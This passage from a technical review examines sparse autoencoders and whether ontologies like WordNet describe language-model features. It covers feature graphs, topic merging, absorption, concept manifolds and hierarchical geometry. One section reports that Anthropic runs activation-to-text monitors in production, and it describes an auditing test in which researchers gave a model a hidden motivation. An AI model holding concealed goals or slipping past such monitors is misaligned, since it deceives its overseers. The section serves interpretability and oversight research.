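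In that trial, the strength of a link was only weakly related to the similarity of the two decoder vectors. The ICML study, which used Gemma Scope SAEs on web text and a dataset about hazardous biology, likewise found that neither decoder similarity nor raw correlation explained its graphs well. These graphs were sparse, stable under resampling and divided into modules, and many neighbouring features had related meanings. Some of the organisation appeared in both datasets and some in only one.

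So a flat dictionary contains relations between features that nobody put there. But there is no single correct map of them, because which features count as neighbours depends on the measure used and partly on the texts. The links also have no direction or stated type, so they can't by themselves show that one concept is a kind of another.

### Merging features into topics

Girrbach and Akata's derivation of the SAE loss from a topic model also led to a practical method, SAE-TM. It gives each frozen feature a distribution over words, then merges the features into as many topics as the reader wants.

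To decide which features to merge, Girrbach and Akata represent each one by the average vector of its most probable words, weighted by their probabilities. The k-means algorithm sorts these averages into groups. A group's word distribution is the average of its members' distributions, weighted by each feature's typical share of a document's activation, $\bar{\theta}_k$:

$$p(w \mid \text{topic}) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{topic}} \bar{\theta}_k B_{kw}}{\sum_{k \in \text{topic}} \bar{\theta}_k}$$

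Suppose the topic consists of a dog feature that is inactive on corgis and a corgi feature with a quarter of its typical share.

| | dog | greyhound | poodle | corgi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature, share 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Corgi feature, share 0.002 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Merged topic | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The merged topic covers all the breeds, which neither feature did alone. A reader who wants more detail can ask for more topics without retraining the SAE. For example, Girrbach and Akata used 100 topics to compare four large image collections and found that ImageNet had more plants and animals and fewer scenes of people than the others.

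The evaluation compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on five text collections, including news, reviews and tweets. In the intruder test, a judge sees five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Number of topics | SAE-TM (% of intruders found) | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.31 | 44.61 |
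| 100 | 51.48 | 38.49 |
| 200 | 46.63 | 37.56 |
| 300 | 43.50 | 33.38 |
| 500 | 40.49 | 31.79 |

SAE-TM also had the highest ratings for how well a topic's words belong together, scoring 77.25 out of 100 with 50 topics, against 70.24 for the next best model. Its topics were slightly less distinct than those of TSCTM, the runner-up in the 50-topic intruder test. On image collections, its lead in the intruder test almost disappeared at 50 topics (42.57% against 42.30%). Girrbach and Akata suggest that some image features represent things that are hard to put into words, so they get common words that explain little.

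The judge was Phi-4, a language model. Girrbach and Akata cite earlier work in which such judges agreed with people, but they did not ask people to judge these topics. Some of the lead may also come from the merging step, which groups features with similar words before the judge looks for words that don't fit. The scores fall as the topics become finer. With 3,072 features, a topic contains about 61 features on average when there are 50 topics and about six when there are 500, so the highest score is for broad themes, which are far from single features. The SAEs also take embeddings of whole documents as input, not activations on single tokens.

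### What happens to the links after absorption

The main objection is that organising features afterwards can't restore a general feature that absorption has damaged. Absorption can also remove the evidence for a link between "dog" and "corgi". Suppose 1% of texts are about dogs and a fifth of those are about corgis. As before, the separate features have perpendicular directions, and after absorption the corgi feature's direction includes "dog". If each feature is simply on or off for a whole text, three common measures of relatedness give these results:

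| Measure for "dog" and "corgi" | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correlation of activations | 0.45 | −0.004 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder vectors | 0 | 0.71 |

A co-occurrence graph would show the link only when the features work properly. Conditional dependence would probably miss it otherwise too, since a pair that is never active together is unlikely to pass the screening. Decoder similarity does the opposite, which may partly explain why it agrees so poorly with graphs based on activity.

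Defenders of the flat dictionary can reply that comparing the measures still reveals the damage from absorption. A pair of features with similar directions that are never active together is suspicious, and so is a feature labelled "dog" whose word distribution lacks "corgi". An architecture that activates a child feature only with its parent enforces the link between them, so a mistaken link looks as regular as a correct one. However, similar directions without shared activity don't always indicate absorption. If "dog" has split completely, the features for corgis and greyhounds will also have similar directions (a cosine of 0.5 in the example) and never be active together. Someone would still have to read the texts to tell splitting from absorption.

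A merged topic is a partial repair, because a reader can treat "dog or corgi" as one unit. It is less useful for changing the model's behaviour, because turning off both features on a corgi text removes what is specific to corgis as well as "dog". Separating the two directions again is possible, but it requires altering the dictionary and knowing which part of the corgi feature belongs to "dog".

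### Translating activations into text

If readability belongs to the description, it may be possible to describe an activation vector without a dictionary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved in this direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these interact, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations directly. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although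 the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA is designed to rebuild an activation vector from a simpler code, but its code is ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns the vector into text, and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction more accurate. As with an SAE, the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being understandable or faithful, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative as training went on.

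Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents NLAs as an answer to a weakness of SAEs, whose outputs trained researchers still have to interpret. In one test, auditors investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. With NLAs but no access to the training data that implanted the motivation, they identified it 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

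These explanations are easy to read, so the main difficulty is faithfulness. They sometimes include details missing from the original text, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An invented account of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which a person can check against the text. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for general themes and looks for confirmation from independent methods. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation vector, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

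This weakens the case for improving dictionaries mainly to make them readable. Free text can mention both "corgi" and "dog" without anyone linking two features, and it needs no ontology to supply the names. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These decisions reflect what the two teams expect to be useful soon, and neither is a test of structured SAEs.

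A dictionary still offers fixed units. Researchers can measure the same feature on millions of texts with little compute, compare its activation between texts, and change it, whereas two explanations of similar vectors may use different words. For those purposes, being active whenever its concept is present matters more for a feature than having a good label, and better descriptions after training can't change when a feature is active.

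## The case that word ontologies misdescribe model internals

Binding features to WordNet or MeSH makes sense only if a language model's features resemble the concepts those resources list. The most sceptical researchers doubt that they do. They think an ontology records how people sort words, and that using it as a prior would make features look familiar while misdescribing the model. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, so it bears on ontologies only indirectly.

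### Features that no ontology lists

WordNet leaves out function words, which account for many features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes several other kinds of feature that have no WordNet entry, found among the dense features (those active on more than 10% of tokens) in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

- Position features follow the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
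- Alphabet features make the next token more or less likely to begin with a certain letter. The model's final layer had 114 of them. For one, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with D.
- Some features affect how confident the model is in its prediction, whatever the prediction may be.

Dense features are unlikely to be by-products of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, very few dense features appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

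Dense features take up much of a reader's time even though they are a small part of the dictionary. The final layer had 21 dense alphabet features, about 20% of all its dense features, which implies a total of roughly 105. If each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token activates ten or more. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, so some of the rest may be noise.

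A better ontology might start with parts of speech, for which linguists have standard lists. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 such categories match the features of an SAE for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. For each category, they trained a classifier and ranked the features by how strongly they pointed to that category. They took features from the top of the list until at least one was active on 95% of the category's words.

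The 17 groups contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these features identified parts of speech about as accurately as one that used all 130,000 (roughly 88%). But the groups often activated on words from other categories. Exclusivity averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that words of a category activate only that category's group and 0.06 is chance. In short sentences such as "I see the dog", the right group was active for 94% of words, but only 19% of the active groups were right. Some of the confusion came from features that respond to the first word of any sentence. So even with a list of categories made for the purpose, no single feature matches the node for "noun".

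Defenders of ontologies can answer that a prior doesn't have to cover everything, since the free features that Yang and colleagues gave AlignSAE can hold whatever the ontology lacks. These features protect the reconstruction, but they are no easier to understand than the features of a flat SAE.

A missing concept can also activate the wrong slot, as when TaxoSAE classified pigs as cows. A simple threshold on the highest slot score would catch most such cases, however. Guo and colleagues found that this score was typically half its usual level on questions about animals without a slot, and that for 72.5% of these questions it was lower than for 95% of the questions about trained animals.

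### Words, senses and contexts

An ontology lists words or their senses, while an activation vector depends on everything the model has learned about an input. For example, Grandien and colleagues built a hierarchy from features that tended to be active together in an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors. A general feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A billiards table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but CLIP learns from images with captions, and the captions for both use the word "pool".

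WordNet lists these senses of "pool" separately, so a prior based on WordNet would work against a connection that CLIP has made. Most ConceptNet nodes are words that aren't split by meaning, so ConceptNet would fit CLIP better in this example, even though it describes the world more crudely.

Other features seem to change meaning from text to text. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of features with nearly opposite directions. In one text, the first feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

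To see whether the pair of features affected the model's output, Sun and colleagues boosted one feature or the other, let the model continue the text, and asked a second language model which feature's passages the continuation resembled. The share of "unclear" judgements was 4.3% when the passages came from the same text and 71.1% when they came from other texts. The features may therefore mark whichever topic is current, much as "it" refers to different things in different sentences. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each feature has one fixed meaning too abstract to describe easily.

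Any fixed label has this problem, including one a person writes without an ontology. But the clearest cases are dense features, and many sparser features have steadier meanings. Labelled examples also help with ambiguous words, because someone training a slot for billiards can leave out examples where "pool" means a swimming pool. The slot would then separate the two senses, even if the model's representations of them are close together.

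### Relations other than "is a kind of"

Grandien and colleagues found angels under birds in the same hierarchy as "pool", probably because both have wings and feathers. They also found eggs under chickens, which makes sense, but an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Their definition of a hierarchy allows for looser links, such as from tennis to tennis racket. Looser links support weaker rules. For example, the researchers point out that a picture can clearly show a racket without showing whether it is for tennis or squash.

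*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence about how features are related. The researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of 2,304 meta-features.

| Feature | Some of its meta-features |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
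| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

An ontology could supply some of these links, since Einstein was a scientist and Android is an operating system. But "German" is an attribute, "electricity" and "Californian cities" are associations, and the initial letters concern spelling. A tree norm built from a taxonomy would link Einstein to scientists and treat everything else in the first row as unrelated.

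Leask and colleagues tested the descriptions of meta-features by giving GPT-4o-mini the ones for a single feature and having it pick that feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so a list of meta-features leaves out much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

Researchers can use structures other than a taxonomy. AlignSAE's slots stand for relations, and ConceptNet includes links for mere association. Using more kinds of links would describe more of the table, but only "is a kind of" supports a firm rule about which features should be active together.

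### Concepts that lie on curves

A slot gives each concept a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Temperatures vary along a scale, for example, and the days of the week repeat. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that lie on manifolds, by which they mean curves or surfaces in the space of activations. They replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points:

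$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the formula behind ordinary SAEs.

The researchers filled sentence templates with days, ages, temperatures, colours and other values, and collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface on which the hues ran in a circle. When the researchers gradually moved an activation vector from one typical position to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the shape affects the model's output.

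An SAE can represent a loop in more than one way. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday about 51 degrees further around. Four features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ can reconstruct every day exactly. Tuesday activates the first two at 0.62 and 0.78. But the first feature is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the second on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so neither stands for a single day. Seven features, one for each day, would also work and would match the nodes of an ontology, but a taxonomy would not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

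Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second tiling. They trained five kinds of SAE, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka versions, on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, these SAEs achieved neither solution cleanly. They spread each manifold over overlapping features that far outnumbered its dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features for the decade and others for the last digit, so "1987" might activate one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7. An ontology of dates would probably include the 1980s but not years ending in 7.

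Curves also make it harder to change a concept through one feature. In the circle example, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and no day lies at that point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable.

Nothing stops an ontology node from having several features, though. The supervised method for Stable Diffusion gave each concept a block of ten numbers, which leaves room for a curve. Researchers can also look for the groups after training. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the pattern of active and inactive features:

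$$\log p(\mathbf{a}) = \text{const} + \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

The value $a_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $b_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling $K_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be active when the other isn't, after allowing for all the other features. Either sign can show that features belong together, since features for Monday and Tuesday are related even though they are seldom active at once. The method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers regard the method as a workaround until someone designs an SAE that learns whole manifolds.

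They chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results don't show how many of a model's concepts have curved representations. A single direction may be enough to represent "corgi".

### Units that depend on the SAE

If several sets of features can cover the same circle, two training runs may end up with different ones, and Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why dictionaries vary between runs. The type of SAE matters too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that an SAE's encoder restricts the shape of the region where a feature can be active:

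$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{\mathbf{x} : f_k(\mathbf{x}) > 0\}$$

A feature in a ReLU encoder is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents "small", "medium" and "large" at positions 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. Any ReLU feature that is active on "medium" is also active on "small" or "large", so none can represent "medium" alone. A TopK encoder distinguishes concepts by their angle, which is the same for all three, so it can't separate them either.

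The researchers' own design, SpaDE, gives each feature a prototype $\mathbf{w}_i$ and scores it by distance:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{sparsemax}(\mathbf{v}), \qquad v_i = -\lambda \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert_2^2$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative activations that add up to 1, many of which can be zero. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the scores for "medium" are −1, 0 and −1, and the activations are 0, 1 and 0.

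In a test on artificial clusters of points, the best ReLU features identified an easily separated cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) but never scored above 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues focused on concepts that exclude one another, whereas "dog" and "corgi" should occur together, so these tests don't show which design best suits a hierarchy.

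An SAE's features also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching that inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. One GPT-2 SAE had 1,536 features, and 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half its size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

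Larger SAE dictionaries contain more features that combine concepts. A small SAE might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one might have a single "blue square" feature, so that one feature is active instead of two. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size is likely to produce a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Matching features to an ontology would therefore give a different result for each dictionary. Luo and colleagues more optimistically interpret different sizes as showing different levels of one hierarchy, but combinations such as "blue square" belong under two parents at once, which a tree doesn't allow.

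The work on SAE design also supports the defenders of ontologies, because it shows that every SAE imposes some prior, even a flat one. An ontology therefore wouldn't distort otherwise neutral results. But some priors are better than others, and this work doesn't establish that WordNet is one of the better ones. Hindupur and colleagues based SpaDE on properties that other researchers had observed in activations, whereas WordNet's structure comes from the study of words.

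### Familiar names and unused features

Defenders can also argue that the prior can be soft, so that clear evidence in the activations overrides it. Training will break a wrong link if keeping it adds more to the reconstruction error than breaking it adds to the penalty. The topic model treeLFA, for example, performed about as well with an incorrect tree as without one.

When two sets of features fit the data equally well, even a weak ontology prior can determine which one a sparse autoencoder learns. For example, separate features for "dog" and "corgi" reconstruct an activation vector exactly as well as a merged feature. The resulting features may be easier to read, but a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model represents the concepts that way.

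A feature can even be active on exactly the right texts and still misdescribe the model. Suppose a model represents "employer" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, but its later layers use only $\mathbf{u}$. A slot with direction $\mathbf{v}$ and activation $z$ could identify every text about an employer. Yet removing its contribution would change nothing that the later layers use:

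$$\mathbf{u}^\top(\mathbf{x} - z\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

Correlations can't reveal this, because $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are always present together. A causal test changes the feature and runs the rest of the model:

1. Remove the feature's contribution on texts that contain the concept. Answers that depend on the concept should get worse, and other answers should stay the same.
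2. Replace it with the feature for another concept, at a strength that occurs naturally. The answer should change to the one that the new concept implies.
3. Repeat both steps with a random direction of the same length, and with features from an SAE trained on a shuffled ontology. If these controls work equally well, the results don't support the feature's name.
4. To test a link, remove the parent and the child separately. Removing "dog" should affect what the model predicts about every breed, including corgis, while removing "corgi" should affect only what is particular to corgis.

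The first two steps can give conflicting results. A successful replacement shows that a direction can change the answer, but the model may not normally use that direction. If removing a feature has no effect, the feature may be unused, or another direction may carry the same information.

Named slots have passed some of these tests and failed others. Switching off TaxoSAE's slots had very selective effects. But in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Guo and colleagues found that the right bottom-level slot was the most active on 95.1% of questions, while only 3.9% of swaps succeeded. The swaps may fail because later layers collect the same information again from earlier tokens. Part-of-speech features in the SAE for Llama 3 8B have not been tested this way, and Bondielli and colleagues caution that these features predict the categories but may play no part in how the model processes grammar.

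Some features have a clear effect but no obvious name. Sun and colleagues found a pair of features in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B that they couldn't interpret from the tokens the pair was active on or the tokens it promoted. When they removed the pair's direction, the model's predictions became more confident. The effect shrank substantially when they held the later rescaling of the activations fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence through the rescaling. Someone who checked only the features that matched an ontology would have missed this pair.

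## Whether language models store concepts in the shape of an ontology

The usefulness of an ontology prior depends largely on whether a language model's own representations are hierarchical. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make the clearest proposal, which is that the vector for a specific concept is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset. In the corgi example, $\mathbf{p}$ is the parent vector for "dog" and $\mathbf{d}$ is the offset that distinguishes corgis. The H-SAE builds on the same idea.

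### A parent plus a perpendicular offset

Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model, where it turns its final activation vector into probabilities for the next token. Every token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. If $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector for a text $x$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y')}}$$

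They treat a concept as a set of tokens. "Mammal" is a child of "animal" because every token for a mammal is also a token for an animal. A vector represents a concept if adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes the concept's tokens more probable without changing their probabilities relative to one another. For example, adding the "animal" vector should make "dog" and "parrot" more probable relative to "oak", but it shouldn't change the probability of "dog" relative to "parrot".

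All animal tokens must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. What separates mammals from other animals can't lie along that vector, which gives the predicted right angle:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Suppose the vectors for animal, mammal and bird are $(2, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The offsets from animal to mammal and bird are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, both perpendicular to the animal vector. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they share the animal part. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish for animal, form a polytope, a shape with one corner per member.

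Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

A matching change to $\lambda(x)$ keeps the model's predictions the same. The right angles disappeared when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

### Nearly a thousand WordNet concepts

The main tests used Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues grouped each WordNet concept with all its descendants, and kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words are close together and far from zero.

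To check the concept vectors, the researchers estimated each one from 70% of the concept's words and measured where the other 30% fell. On a scale where 1 is the predicted position for members and 0 for everything else, held-out members were close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, held-out members also fell close to 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the offset from parent to child was also close to 0, as the theory predicts. LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results.

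They also tested the effect of moving from "plant" towards "animal". This changed the log of the probability ratio between animal and plant words by 5.13 on average, and the log ratio between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for the second figure was 1.22, so many individual pairs did shift. Calculating these numbers doesn't require running the model on any text, because the change at the final layer is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two word vectors. The test is therefore another measurement of the same geometry.

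### How perpendicular random vectors are

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, objects that such right angles appear almost everywhere. Its starting point is a fact about high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma 2B,

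$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 0.022$$

A typical pair is therefore within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, and 95% of pairs are within 2.5 degrees. In two dimensions, half of all pairs would be more than 45 degrees from a right angle. A set of 593 random vectors has 175,528 pairs, but the largest cosine among them would probably be only about 0.1.

The post supports this with experiments. Its earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists the invented categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The original code produced similar right angles and polytopes for these categories, and also for animal categories when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained. The objection to the polytopes is hard to answer because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so finding a triangle is no evidence of meaning.

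The objection to the right angles needs another step, because Park and colleagues compare the parent's vector with the difference between the child's and the parent's, not with an unrelated vector. If the child's and parent's vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the parent's vector and that difference would be −0.71, so high dimension alone would make the test fail. To pass, the child's vector has to contain the whole of the parent's.

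Invented categories can pass because the child's words are also among the parent's words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* gives an example with six perpendicular token vectors, $a$ to $f$. The made-up concept "blegg" covers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its child "lant" covers only $a$. If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens,

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}^\top(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

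The post sums the tokens, which gives −2, but Park and colleagues' scaling requires the average. Whitening makes token vectors exactly perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma 2B has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the argument holds approximately for that model.

### Controls for shared words

In a reply on LessWrong, Park agreed that the first version of the experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described the ones added since. One pairs each concept with a random parent, and another shuffles the word vectors, which keeps the overlap between word sets but removes their meaning. With the full word sets, the shuffled vectors still gave right angles, so the critics were right that overlap is enough to produce them.

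The most useful control reduces the overlap between parent and child by estimating each concept from an independent random 70% of its words. The right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones, for which Park and colleagues mention a cosine of −0.2. A short calculation gives about the same figure. Suppose a child has $N$ unrelated words, its parent has $2N$, and every word vector has length 1. The two samples share about $0.49N$ words, so the dot product of their averages is $0.5/N$. This is less than the parent's squared length of $0.714/N$, so the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is negative, at −0.24. The right angles remain for real concepts because their words have something in common, which can be found from either sample.

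This control addresses the claim in the ICLR abstract that the orthogonality is "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", but it doesn't establish that WordNet has grouped the concepts correctly. Suppose dogs, chairs and metals are three coherent groups with vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. A nonsensical parent covering all three would have the vector $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and the offset for dogs, $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, would be perpendicular to it. Held-out words from the three groups would also have a normalized projection of 1 onto the parent vector.

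| Child and parent | Cosine of parent and offset |
|---|---|
| WordNet concepts in Gemma 2B, separate 70% samples | Near 0 (measured) |
| Unrelated vectors of equal length | −0.71 (calculated) |
| Shuffled words, full sets | 0 (calculated) |
| Shuffled words, separate 70% samples | −0.24 (calculated) |
| Dogs, under a parent of dogs, chairs and metals | 0 (calculated) |

Similarity between siblings is better evidence for the grouping than similarity between parents and children. In the example, dogs and chairs have a cosine of 0, whereas mammals and birds should share an animal component. Park and colleagues found that cosine similarities between concepts followed distances in WordNet. Shuffling the word vectors made siblings nearly perpendicular but left parents similar to their children because of the overlap.

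The dispute over emotions also concerns sibling concepts. The critics expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions and objected that they looked perpendicular. Park replied that the critics had made their plot without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22. A positive value makes sense if both are kinds of emotion, although it also means that they aren't opposites in this geometry.

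*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests the direction of the links. It infers that one concept is a kind of another if the first concept's vector projects strongly onto the second's attributes. Checked against WordNet, the inferred links had F1 scores of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals in a LLaMA model and 75.6 for food in Gemma. These scores are better than those from random guessing or a method based on average vectors and show a clear signal, but many links are still wrong or missing.

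### A hierarchy from word counts

A hierarchy in word vectors doesn't require a special mechanism for storing hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. Their measure is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. It is zero if two words meet only as often as chance would predict. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between the words. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$ at distance $d$.

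This is enough to produce a hierarchy. Take the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", with the first two under "animal" and the others under "plant". The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for siblings and 0.014 for words in different branches. If these are the dot products between word vectors, the vectors vary along the following directions:

| Direction | Strength (eigenvalue) |
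|---|---|
| All four words together | 2.161 |
| Animals against plants | 2.105 |
| Bird against fish, or flower against tree | 1.801 |

Broad divisions are stronger than narrow ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for larger regular trees, then test it on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns them from word co-occurrence, and Gemma 2B's unembeddings both matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles.

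So the geometry is real, but it doesn't show that the model uses the hierarchy in its computations. A prior based on WordNet could still match the geometry, whatever its cause. But the sample favours WordNet, because Nava and Wyart kept only words that are single tokens and have one meaning within the set. They leave open how a model uses context to interpret ambiguous words such as "pool", for which an ontology is most likely to mislead.

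### Reading the parent from a word in context

Unembedding vectors are the same in every text, whereas most SAEs work on context-dependent activations from earlier layers. Park and colleagues warn that their whitening method applies only to the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies intermediate layers and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

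They used prompts such as "Osaka is part of" and learned a linear map from the child's activation to its parent's, with a separate map for each level and subject. They inverted each map to get a direction for each parent in the space of child activations, then predicted the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. To see whether the location maps worked on new branches, they trained them on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also swapped parents by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, and counted a swap as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

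| Llama 3.1 8B | Right parent, average of children (%) | Right parent, linear classifier (%) | Right parent, learned map (%) | Successful swaps, learned map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Research topics | 29 | 36 | 52 | 35 |
| People | 47 | 63 | 89 | 65 |
| Organisations | 35 | 72 | 93 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 55 | 72 | 57 |

This is the best evidence that activations in context carry information about parent concepts, and that this information can affect answers. The learned map did better even though the classifier had seen some of the test data. The relevant information occupied roughly 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Each subject tended to have its own subspace, but the hierarchies inside these subspaces had similar structures.

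The result is less helpful for an ontology prior for several reasons. Sakata and colleagues prompted the model for the parent and kept only cases where it answered correctly. A model might represent "Japan" less strongly when a text mentions Osaka in passing. They also didn't compare the real hierarchy with a shuffled one. Good readout didn't guarantee control here either. In Qwen3 14B, the map gave the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of swaps succeeded.

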